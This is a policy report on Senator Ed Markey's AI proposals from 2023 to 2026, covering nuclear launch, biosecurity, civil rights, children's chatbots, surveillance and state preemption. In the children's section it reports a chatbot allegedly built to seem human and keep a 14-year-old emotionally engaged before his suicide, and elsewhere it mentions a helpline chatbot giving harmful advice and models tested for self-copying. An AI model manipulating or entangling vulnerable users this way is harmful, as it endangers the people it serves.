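# Ed Markey's public statements on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

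## Markey's background and his 2023 bills on nuclear launch and biological weapons

Edward J. Markey is a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. He entered the House of Representatives in 1976 and served there until 2013, when he won a special election for the Senate seat John Kerry had left to become secretary of state. His Senate committees include Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles much of technology policy, and Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions.

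Markey worked on communications law for decades in the House. He helped write the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened telephone and cable markets to more competition, and led the House effort behind the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. He has worked on arms control just as long. He backed the campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s, and in May 2023 his office was promoting a bill with Representative Jim McGovern for a "21st century freeze" on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

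Markey's statements on AI since 2023 concern two kinds of danger, present harms and catastrophic risk. Present harms are damage that AI systems are already doing to people, such as biased loan decisions, constant monitoring at work and chatbots that manipulate children. His AI Accountability Agenda of July 2026 calls them "immediate harms". Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or a comparable disaster through a nuclear launch, a biological weapon or the loss of human control over AI itself. Unlike present harms, catastrophic risk has no victims yet whom a senator can bring to a hearing, so the case for a law rests on forecasts, laboratory studies and near misses. The three bills on nuclear launch and biological weapons that Markey introduced between April and July 2023 all deal with catastrophic risk.

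### The ban on launch by machine

In late April 2023 Markey announced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act with Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Ken Buck of Colorado, a Republican. Framingham Source, a local news site in Massachusetts, reprinted the announcement, in which Markey said that humans, not robots, must "hold the power alone to command, control, and launch nuclear weapons". He also called for keeping humans "in the loop" on all life-or-death decisions about using deadly force, "especially for our most dangerous weapons".

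The U.S. Senate text of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would bar the use of federal funds from any fiscal year to use an autonomous weapons system without meaningful human control to launch a nuclear weapon or to select or engage targets for such a launch. The bill takes its definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which sets the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. The definition covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

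The ban depends on the phrase "meaningful human control". In general use, it means that a person, not an automated system, decides to use a weapon, and people often treat it as a synonym for a "human in the loop". The bill defines it more exactly, requiring a person to control the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of use. An officer who merely presses a key when a screen prompts him would be loosely "in the loop", but would not control the target or the timing. The definition is weak in one respect, since it does not specify how much time or information a person needs for the control to count as real.

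A separate clause gives the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. It states that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that nuclear weapons outside meaningful human control cannot properly comply with the laws of war.

Support was bipartisan only in the House. The American Institute of Physics' page on the House bill (2023) lists five Republican and twenty Democratic cosponsors. In the Senate, Markey had the support of Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders, but no Republicans. Buck gave reasons for joining that recur in 2026. He thought military use of AI could be appropriate for national security, but he opposed its use with nuclear weapons without a human chain of command, which he called "reckless, dangerous".

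The bill never passed. It was formally introduced in the Senate on 1 May 2023 and went the same day to the Armed Services Committee, where Warren has a seat and Markey does not. ProPublica's page on the bill (2023) shows that referral as the last major action. *S1394* (2023), on the legislative tracker BillTrack50, lists the bill as dead on 3 January 2025, when that Congress ended and all its unfinished bills lapsed. The House companion did not advance past introduction.

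Fox News (2023) reported that in July 2023 Markey also filed more than a dozen amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law to which members often attach measures that would not pass alone. One of them contained the launch ban. Markey used the 78th anniversary of the first nuclear test, which fell that weekend, to call the militarization of AI "a new kind of nuclear threat". He said Congress had to "keep AI away from the nuclear button before it's too late". This attempt failed too, and senators were still seeking the same prohibition three years later.

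The Pentagon already had a policy to the same effect as the ban, as MeriTalk (2023), a trade publication on government technology, noted in its report on the bill. Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the department's statement of nuclear strategy, the United States keeps a human in the loop for every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Markey's office did not dispute this, and presented the bill as a way to write existing policy into law and guard nuclear command against "any future change in policy". A defence secretary can replace a posture review without a vote, whereas repealing a statute requires both chambers of Congress and either the president's signature or a veto override.

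That reply was hypothetical in 2023, but it has looked stronger since. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports two policy changes within six months. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require its AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, an order at the root of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. On 5 June, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. These documents are good evidence of how fast an administration can reopen its own rules on military AI, though they are weak evidence that the danger Markey described was close, since neither proposes letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon. Under an "any lawful use" standard, the only remaining limits are those in law, so a statute matters more than it did in 2023. Markey's drafters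 had foreseen part of this problem. They defined an autonomous weapon by the directive's wording on the day the bill becomes law, so that a later rewrite could not loosen the ban.

### What a launch ban leaves open

Before a president orders the use of nuclear weapons, satellites and radars report a possible attack, officers and software judge whether the report is real, planners match weapons to targets, and advisers present a set of options. The president may have only minutes to choose, and crews then carry out the order. Markey's bill would bar the Pentagon from spending money to use a system that chooses its own targets and strikes them with nuclear weapons without human control. A program that only flags an incoming missile, ranks targets for a human planner or drafts advice for the president is not an autonomous weapons system under the directive's definition, so the funding ban would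 not apply to it.

The greater danger may lie in those earlier steps. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Whatever he decided, a ban on machine launch would not have been broken that night, because the danger was that a person would act on a machine's wrong reading. A president who hears that an AI system rates an attack as almost certain still makes the decision, but may have little independent basis for it.

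On this point, the 2022 policy was broader than the bill that Markey's office said would codify it. The policy covers actions critical to "informing" a president's decision as well as to executing it. The State Department's February 2023 declaration on military AI, which the bill cites among its findings, uses the same two words. The operative section of the Senate text has no counterpart to "informing". The omission may have been deliberate, since warning systems have run on software for decades, a ban on AI anywhere near them would be hard to write and even harder to follow, and a narrow bill had a better chance with Republicans like Buck. But if the bill had passed, it would have put only the less contested half of the policy into law and left the Pentagon to keep or drop the other half.

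### The idea returns in 2026

The launch ban came closest to enactment in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027, which Markey did not write. The committee approved the draft on 10 June 2026. Liang reports that it would categorically prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and traces the provision to the 2023 effort by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck. The surrounding language comes largely from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, introduced two days before the approval, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the base text.

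The committee's wording is broader than Markey's because it applies to AI in any launch decision, whether or not the system counts as an autonomous weapon. But it does not cover nuclear targeting, whereas the 2023 bill at least barred autonomous systems from selecting the targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York had introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out.

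The draft sets a less strict standard for non-nuclear weapons, requiring personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase already appears in Directive 3000.09 and, according to Liang, has never been clearly defined. The committee tried to define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, that the system record how it selected its targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

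Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan's *AI Guardrails Act* also combines more military AI with a few fixed prohibitions. Her office's summary of the bill first calls on the Pentagon to adopt AI "at speed and at scale", then lists three uses that the bill would forbid. The first is launching or detonating nuclear weapons, on the ground that the decision belongs solely to the commander in chief. The other two are domestic mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement. Buck had made much the same argument three years before. It helps explain why the launch ban has advanced further than anything else Markey has proposed on catastrophic risk, since a senator can vote for the ban and still want the armed forces to use far more AI.

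Whether the ban becomes law depends on the defence bill that contains it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a motion to take up the Senate version failed on 14 July 2026 by 50 votes to 46, where it needed 60 in favour. CBS News, in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026), attributed the failure to Democrats, Markey's own party, who opposed the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

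The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Liang describes the committee version of the House bill as less detailed on autonomous weapons, because it tells the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves more of the detail to the department. A House rule also joined the defence bill to the SAVE America Act, which would tighten identification requirements for voters. Lee (2026) explains in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until that act reached him, while Republican leaders in the Senate said they lacked the votes to pass it.

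By 24 July 2026 the NDAA had not become law, and the Senate had taken no further step towards debating it. A summer delay does not usually stop the bill from passing. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress has finished it, on average, 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October. But the launch ban would also have to remain in the bill after the House and Senate negotiate the final text.

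### The biosecurity bills with Ted Budd

On 18 July 2023, days after he filed the NDAA amendments, Markey introduced two bills on biological and chemical weapons with Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. Unlike with the launch bill, Markey had a Republican partner in the Senate and a seat on the committee in charge of the subject, the health committee, where Budd also sat.

The first of the pair would have given new duties to the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, who leads the health department's planning for emergencies such as pandemics. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* would require the assistant secretary to assess whether advances in AI, including open-source models and the large language models behind chatbots, could help someone develop new pathogens or chemical weapons, on purpose or by accident. It would also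 require a response in the form of "strategic initiatives or activities", which is broadly worded. These may include monitoring biological risks that could cause sudden and extraordinary loss of life, and adding a summary of the findings to the National Health Security Strategy, which the government already publishes. Senator Budd's office said in *Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats* that the official would have to report to Congress, but the bill's text uses the word "may".

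Under the second bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, the health secretary would have to draw up a plan for responding to the same dangers, whose seriousness the department would assess under the Risk Assessment Act.

Markey argued for both bills from precedent. Washington had "fallen behind before" on the dangers of new technologies, he said in the announcement by Senator Markey's office (2023), and he warned that without prevention Americans would live with the consequences "for decades to come". He did not name the technologies. His argument is modest because it does not depend on any estimate of how likely an AI-assisted attack is. If officials are usually late, and a late response to a pandemic weapon would lead to a great many deaths, then an early assessment is worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely. Budd said more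 plainly that the government "must not be caught flat-footed".

Four organisations endorsed the Risk Assessment Act: the Federation of American Scientists, the Institute for Progress, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. That bill lapsed with the old Congress, but Markey and Budd reintroduced the Strategy Act on 11 February 2025. The statement from Markey's office, *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), repeats the 2023 line about falling behind and adds a call for "robust federal investment in research". Without the Risk Assessment Act, the plan lacks the study that was meant to inform it, although a health secretary who wanted to write a serious strategy would presumably have to commission one.

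The two senators' offices cited two studies as evidence. The first, in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, found that AI could quickly design new, highly toxic compounds. Both offices date it to 2019, which appears to be a mistake, since the paper that fits the description, on the misuse of drug-discovery software, came out in March 2022. The researchers worked on a computer and made none of the compounds, so the study does not show how hard they would be to produce. In the second study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training asked chatbots about viruses that could cause pandemics. Markey's office wrote that chatbots "can help people without laboratory training to develop viruses", but the students only obtained information and did not develop any viruses. The exercise also had no comparison group limited to a search engine, so it could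 not show how much the chatbots had added.

In 2025 Markey's office also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek would give instructions for an attack with a biological weapon. The report is evidence of weak safeguards, but it does not establish that the instructions would have worked.

Later studies give stronger evidence of what the models know. In April 2025 researchers published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical laboratory problems, and OpenAI's o3 model outscored most of the expert virologists who took it. The next month Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model under tighter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give real help to a person with basic technical training. Evidence on what novices can do with that knowledge is more mixed. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in the summer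 of 2025 and published it in early 2026. Beginners with AI models completed a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet. The models in that trial are now well over a year old, so the result offers limited reassurance. Together, these findings seem to make a stronger case for the assessment that Markey and Budd proposed in 2023 than the two studies they could cite at the time.

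The bills would have gathered knowledge and produced plans, but placed no duty on the companies that build the models. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, classes both the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* and the 2023 nuclear launch bill as applying mainly to government. That focus is natural for nuclear launch, because the government owns the weapons. It is a limitation for biology, because developers hold the most detailed results on what their models can do, and the Risk Assessment Act would have given the assistant secretary no power to demand them.

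## Discrimination, surveillance and children: the road to the 2026 AI Accountability Agenda

Between the launch bill of May 2023 and the biosecurity bills of July, Markey asked federal auditors to study both kinds of danger together. On 22 June, he and Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who then chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, wrote to Comptroller General Gene Dodaro. Dodaro led the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits and research for Congress. The senators asked for a detailed assessment of the harms of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request.

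Most of the letter (Senator Markey's office, 2023) deals with present harms. The senators cite scammers who imitate relatives' voices, fake pornography of women made without their consent, an eating-disorder helpline whose chatbot gave harmful advice, and a man who took his own life after talking to a chatbot. They also cite racist and sexist stereotypes, defamatory falsehoods, the power and water that data centres use, and the low-paid workers who sort disturbing material so that companies can train their models. One paragraph near the end covers catastrophic risk: chemical and biological weapons, nuclear launch, attacks on infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons and an "existential threat". As evidence, the senators cite a poll in which more than a third of researchers said AI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The poll asked specialists in language processing whether such an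 outcome was plausible, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is likely.

So the letter covers both kinds of danger, though very unevenly. Of its 13 questions to GAO, only the last is directly about risks of injury and death "up to human extinction". The senators don't argue that the two kinds share a cause. They come closest in their third question, on whether pressure to release products quickly reduces testing time. Rushed testing could explain both a bad helpline chatbot and a model that helps someone build a weapon.

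The publicity, by contrast, emphasized extinction. Markey's office put it in the subheading of its announcement, which New Bedford Guide (2023) reprinted, and the trade outlet Next TV headlined its story *Citing Potential Human Extinction, Senators Seek Artificial Intelligence Inquiry*.

GAO took on the work by the end of June, according to FedScoop's *Congressional watchdog agrees to take on generative AI assessment*. It produced four reports. The first, in June 2024, explained the technology and its commercial uses. For the second, that October, GAO interviewed eight developers. Several said they test their models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for the ability to copy themselves autonomously. Their answers bear on the senators' last question, but GAO did not evaluate whether the tests work.

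The third report, GAO's *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025), describes five risks to people, including unsafe systems that give false information or help someone do harm. It warns that "definitive statements" about these risks are difficult because the technology changes quickly and developers withhold key technical details. The fourth, GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. None of the four reports focuses mainly on catastrophic risk. Markey's response to the third, *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (Senator Markey's office, 2025), focused on "real costs to our climate and our communities" and promoted a bill on measuring AI's environmental effects.

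### The AI Civil Rights Act

Markey's main bill on present harms is the AI Civil Rights Act. He introduced it in September 2024 with Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii, as MeriTalk reported, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. He reintroduced it on 2 December 2025, with Representative Yvette Clarke of New York as the House sponsor. At a press conference that week, he said the bill rests on "equity, accountability and choice" (GovExec, 2025). In a written statement that MeriTalk quoted, he warned against abandoning principles "in reckless pursuit of technological superiority".

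The bill regulates decisions that affect a person's access to things such as housing, credit or work, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) calls "consequential actions". Its list covers employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, policing, immigration enforcement, courts, elections, government benefits and public accommodations, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could add to it. The bill covers an algorithm even if it only "facilitates human decision making", so a company could not avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Markey's nuclear launch bill, by contrast, did not restrict advisory software.

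The central prohibition applies to developers, which make the algorithms, and to deployers, which use them in business. Neither may offer or use an algorithm in a way that causes a disparate impact, meaning an unjustified difference in its effects by race, sex, disability, income level or another protected characteristic. A company can justify a difference by showing that its practice is necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. This defence fails if another practice would serve that purpose with a smaller difference.

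Before releasing or using an algorithm, a company must judge whether harm is plausible. If it decides that harm is not plausible, it files that finding with the FTC. Otherwise it must hire an independent auditor who had no part in the product and has no financial stake in the company. The auditor examines the design, training data, test results and any less harmful alternatives. Once the algorithm is in use, the deployer repeats the check every year and brings in an auditor if harm has occurred. Companies must publish summaries of the full evaluations and keep the records for ten years.

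The right to a human decision is less firm in the House text than in Markey's description. GBH's *Markey reintroduces legislation to combat bias in artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the right to appeal to a person among the provisions he called key. The House text gives the FTC two years to write rules on when and how a deployer must offer an appeal, and separate rules on when a person may opt out of the algorithm from the start. The commission would have to consider how practical each right is, so it could decide that some consequential decisions need no human alternative.

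### The Massachusetts renter

The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office illustrates the bill with a real case. In 2021 a Massachusetts woman was refused an apartment because a tenant-screening algorithm gave her a low score. She appealed with references from two landlords showing 16 years of on-time rent, but was refused again and told that no one could override the score. She sued, alleging discrimination by race and income. She also alleged that the score, produced by SafeRent Solutions, relied on credit history and ignored the housing voucher that would have paid much of her rent. She eventually reached a settlement.

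The bill would have applied well before she filled in a form. SafeRent, as the developer, and the building's manager, as the deployer, would each have had to assess whether the score could plausibly harm people on the basis of a protected characteristic. Average credit scores differ by race in the United States, so an honest assessment would almost certainly have found that it could. Independent auditors would then have examined how the score affected different groups and whether another method, such as considering rent history or vouchers, would do less harm. Both companies would also have had to certify that a disparate impact was unlikely. The first step is the weak point, because a company that finds no plausible harm in its own product doesn't have to hire an auditor unless the FTC or a court objects.

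Under the bill, the manager would have had to give her a notice of no more than 500 words about the algorithm when she applied. With suitable FTC rules, she could also have asked for a person to decide instead, and after the refusal she could have appealed to someone with the power to overrule the score, which she could not do in 2021. The reviewer would at least have seen her 16 years of payments, though the bill does not specify how much weight to give them.

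If the appeal had failed, she could have notified the FTC and the state attorney general and then sued for three times her losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater. The manager's yearly check might also have found other applicants with the same problem, most of whom would never have known why they were refused.

### Cost, vagueness and overlap

Audits are expensive, and the House text has no exemption for small businesses. A landlord with a few apartments who buys a screening score is a deployer and has evaluation duties in addition to the developer's. GAO has cautioned that independent review of AI systems can be "costly, and time-consuming", and may still be insufficient. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which supports the bill, says on its page about the *AI Civil Rights Act* that companies' internal checks "aren't enough". This answers the claim that companies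 already test themselves, but it does not reduce the burden on the small landlord. A later version of the bill could let deployers rely on the developer's audit when they use the product as intended.

Some of the duties are also vague. Companies must take "reasonable measures" against harm and certify that an algorithm's benefits to the people it affects likely outweigh its harms. A state attorney general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 per cent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater, so a cautious company might drop a useful tool. Supporters can answer that the FTC would have to specify what a company considers in its first evaluation. They can also answer that courts have applied the disparate-impact test for decades, but the requirement to weigh benefits against harms has no comparable history.

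The bill overlaps with existing law, which already bans discrimination in housing, lending and hiring. The Massachusetts renter won her settlement without a new statute, but it took until late 2024, more than three years after the refusal. The Lawyers' Committee says people often don't know they have been harmed "until it's too late". The bill leaves other laws in force and adds to them in places. Federal housing law covers race but not income level, and the bill covers both. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which makes the bill's provisions for private and state lawsuits more valuable. The order also suggests that the FTC might enforce the new law with little enthusiasm.

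Congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, showed no progress on the Senate bill between its introduction and June 2026.

### Chatbots and children

The 2023 letter had already asked GAO about the effects of generative AI on children and teenagers. In March 2026 Markey introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which deals specifically with chatbots. It would ban advertising to children inside chatbots, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, prohibit manipulative design, and stop chatbots from drawing on unlimited memory when responding to minors.

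The limit on memory is the most unusual of these. Markey's agenda describes children spending hours telling a chatbot their most private feelings, which the chatbot can then use to draw them into a deeper emotional relationship, away from family and friends. Limiting memory would leave the chatbot with less information to use in this way. It would also make the chatbot a worse tutor, since a tutor needs to remember what a pupil found hard last week, and the agenda praises chatbots as on-demand tutors for students with few resources. How much memory the law should allow is therefore a design problem. Most of the bill's protections also depend on a company knowing which of its users are minors.

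The agenda supports the bill with a 2025 Pew Research Center finding that 64 per cent of American teenagers used AI chatbots and 28 per cent used them daily. These figures indicate how many children the bill would affect but not how many come to harm, since a teenager who checks homework with a chatbot every evening is also a daily user.

The agenda illustrates the harm with the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide in 2024 after long, often romantic exchanges with a chatbot. His mother alleged that the company had designed the chatbot "to seem human" and to keep children endlessly engaged. The rules on manipulative design and memory address that allegation fairly directly. The disclosure rule probably does less, because a child can know that a companion is a machine and still become attached to it. None of the four measures covers what a chatbot should do when a child talks about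 suicide.

Markey pairs the bill with COPPA 2.0, an update of his 1998 children's privacy law that would ban targeted advertising to children and teenagers and let families delete a child's data. COPPA 2.0 passed the Senate by unanimous consent, going further than his other proposals on present harms.

### Surveillance at work and on the street

Three of Markey's bills deal with monitoring and automated management at work. The No Robot Bosses Act would forbid employers to rely primarily on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and firing, and would let employees appeal to a person. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit the data employers collect about their staff, ban its sale, and give workers the right to see and correct it. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act would ban dangerous speed quotas. The agenda's example is a 63-year-old delivery driver and Army veteran who learned from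 an automated email in 2021 that he had lost his job. When he appealed, he received only more automated emails.

Markey wants a ban on facial recognition. In 2020, 2021 and 2023, he introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology without Congress's approval and to withhold certain grants from state and local police forces that use it. Since 2025, his statements have concentrated on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP).

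In September 2025, Markey and the Oregon Democrats Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley asked ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people with a phone. They called face-scanning technology "often biased and inaccurate" (Senator Markey's office, *Markey, Wyden, and Merkley Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App*, 2025). They also warned that "ongoing, real-time surveillance" would leave people less able to move or assemble without the government tracking them (quoted in Biometric Update, *Senators call on ICE to halt use of facial recognition*). Better testing could fix a biased scanner, but a perfectly accurate one would make the tracking worse, so a ban makes more sense here than the audits in the AI Civil Rights Act.

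ICE missed the senators' deadline of 2 October. Markey called the silence "unacceptable" in a second letter, which his office published after news reports that agents were scanning faces on the street to check citizenship. On 5 February 2026 he introduced the ICE Out of Our Faces Act. According to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), published by Representative Jayapal's office, the bill would bar ICE and CBP from acquiring or using facial recognition and other biometric identification systems, make them delete the data they hold, and let individuals and state attorneys general seek civil penalties. In Free Press' *Q&A with Sen. Ed Markey*, he said the bill does "one simple thing", which is to stop the two agencies from using the technology.

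The AI Civil Rights Act would cover a company that sells face-scanning software to ICE, but apparently not ICE itself. Although the bill lists policing and immigration enforcement among its consequential decisions, it defines a deployer as someone who uses an algorithm for a commercial act.

### The AI Accountability Agenda

Markey gathered most of his bills on present harms into the AI Accountability Agenda, which he released on 10 July 2026. In the announcement from Senator Markey's office (2026), he complained that for too long the conversation about AI "has been about what's next", when people needed "answers to what's happening right now". His examples of "what's next" were the next breakthrough, headline and promise of the future. He was thus criticizing the industry's promises, and he did not mention people who warn of catastrophe.

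The agenda has six parts: workers, children, civil rights, health care, data centres and taxes. It pairs the AI Civil Rights Act with a bill that would give every federal agency that uses, funds or oversees AI a civil rights office focused on bias. The health care part consists of the Right to Override Act, which would require hospitals and health plans to provide a way for a person to override an AI decision and would protect staff who disagree with one. That part cites a California cancer nurse who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong. Hospital rules required her to act on the alert, and she risked punishment if she got a doctor to override it and was wrong, so she drew blood from the patient, who did not have sepsis.

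Markey's newest proposal, released as a discussion draft, would require companies to get a federal certificate before building a data centre. Stan (2026), in *Ed Markey's AI accountability bills take on Big Tech*, reports that the Federal Communications Commission would issue the certificate if it found that the site "will not harm the public interest". The commission regulates broadcasting and telephone networks and has little experience with power or water supply. Companies would also have to pay for the grid equipment they need, fund new clean energy and storage to match their demand, be able to cut their power use when the grid is under strain, and meet high labour standards.

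The case for the draft includes the example of a Maryland man living on disability payments whose energy bills rose by 80 per cent in three years. The agenda links the increase to data centres on his regional grid, which it says added $9.3 billion to customers' costs in 2025. That is roughly $140 for each of the region's about 67 million people, and businesses pay part of it. Data centres are probably one of several causes of his higher bills.

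A companion bill on environmental reporting has become stricter. The 2024 version would have set up a voluntary framework for AI developers to report their environmental effects. The 2026 version would require data centres to report and would fine those that did not. This change fits GAO's finding that companies generally do not disclose their energy and water use.

The last part, on taxes, contains the Equal Tax Act, which would tax investment income at the same rate as wages for people who make more than $1 million a year. The agenda presents the act as an answer to the wealth that AI companies are creating for their founders and investors, though it would apply equally to fortunes made in oil or property.

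In the section on workers, Markey also looks beyond the present, describing a "longer-term threat" that AI could eliminate millions of jobs, although none of the section's three bills would stop an employer from automating a job. The agenda also cites a poll in which 71 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, an answer that could reflect fear for their jobs or fear of a disaster.

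The agenda contains no proposal on nuclear command, biological weapons or loss of control over AI, all of which fall within the questions Markey and Peters asked GAO in 2023. Markey gave no reason for leaving them out. Their absence is poor evidence that he had dropped them, because the agenda also omits the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which he had introduced only five months earlier. His biosecurity bill with Ted Budd had been before the Senate since February 2025.

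## Who sets the rules for AI companies: state laws, voluntary limits and the Anthropic dispute

Most of the bills in Markey's AI Accountability Agenda would require companies to do things they could already do voluntarily, such as testing an algorithm for bias or reporting a data centre's environmental effects. Markey does not expect them to do enough of this without a law. He opposes letting AI companies set and enforce their own safety rules, and since 2025 he has also fought repeated attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

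### The argument against self-regulation

Markey's argument starts from how companies make money. On 22 January 2026 he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI and other technology companies about advertising in chatbots. The week before, OpenAI had announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, labelled and kept apart from the answers. Quiver Quantitative's *Markey Questions AI Companies on Advertising Plans in Chatbots* (2026) reports that he warned of "blurred advertising", which a user could mistake for a genuine reply, and asked how the companies would target users and handle sensitive conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot about his debts reveals what he might buy, and an advertisement that reads like friendly advice will probably sell more than a banner. Companies therefore probably have a financial incentive to choose the more misleading design, even if nobody there wants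 to mislead anyone.

Markey distrusts AI companies' promises to limit themselves because of what happened with social media, which he discussed in a Senate speech on 3 June 2025. He called a ban on state AI laws "a recipe to repeat the failures from the last decade" and argued that the country had a privacy crisis and a youth mental health crisis "thanks to our failure to regulate Big Tech". He concluded that Congress must pass binding rules and that, until it does, the states must be free to pass theirs. The *Congressional Record* prints the speech under Jeff Merkley's name, apparently by mistake, since the speaker describes himself as the author of the AI Civil Rights Act and Markey's office lists the speech as his.

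The AI industry's own testimony gives this argument some support. On 8 May 2025, four executives urged a hands-off approach before the Senate Commerce Committee, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended "an approach like the internet", which he credited with helping the country flourish. But when Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children, Altman replied "not particularly". *Senate Hearing 119-143* records both remarks. Altman said that companies learn: "People make mistakes and you do it better next time." Markey rejected learning this way when other people are harmed, telling the hearing there was no need "to wait and see if poorly tested and trained algorithms" would hurt marginalized communities, as quoted by the newsletter Nimitz Tech.

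Altman had also changed his position. In 2023 he asked lawmakers to regulate generative AI. But when Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked him in 2025 whether the industry could regulate itself, he said "some policy is good, but it's easy for it to go too far", according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). A company's support for regulation can evidently fade within two years, which is a reason not to rely on it.

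The comparison with social media has weaknesses. Researchers still dispute how much of the rise in teenage distress social media caused. Part of the failure Markey describes was also a choice Congress made in law, not just neglect. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which he helped write, contained the provision now called Section 230, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

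In the speech, Markey cited only present harms: advertisements for dangerous weight-loss drugs aimed at teenage girls, an algorithm that denies an elderly patient care, and biased hiring software. The same reasoning would apply to a company that tests whether its own model could help someone with biological weapons and decides for itself whether the result is safe enough. Markey did not make that argument, and his biosecurity bills with Ted Budd placed no duty on AI companies.

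### The state AI moratorium

The speech was about a clause nearly 300 pages into the House's 2025 budget bill. The clause, which became known as the state AI moratorium, would have barred state and local governments from regulating AI for ten years. It was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws or stops states from making them. Preemption usually replaces state standards with a federal one, but this clause set no federal standard. On the day of the speech, 260 state legislators, half of them Republicans, wrote to Congress to oppose it, and 40 state attorneys general had already done so.

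Markey told the Senate that the moratorium was a policy change with no effect on the federal budget, and that he would raise a point of order against it if it stayed in the budget reconciliation bill. The Senate can pass a reconciliation bill by simple majority, but the Byrd rule lets a senator raise this objection to any provision that does not really concern the budget, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes.

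Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, then rewrote the moratorium. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) describes a version that would have required governments receiving money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme to pause enforcement of their AI rules. That tied the moratorium to federal spending, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, let it stay, so Markey's side now needed votes to stop it.

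Several Republicans were already unhappy with the ban. Rand Paul of Kentucky told Privacy Daily that he was "not much on the federal government telling the states what to do". Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee denounced the ban alongside the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and two state attorneys general, one from each party, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). By 30 June the ban had shrunk to five years, and Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment to strike it, according to MLex's *US Senators Cantwell, Markey issue amendment to strike state AI law pause* (2025). The ACLU (2025) urged senators to vote for the amendment, arguing that the ban would undermine state protections against discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment.

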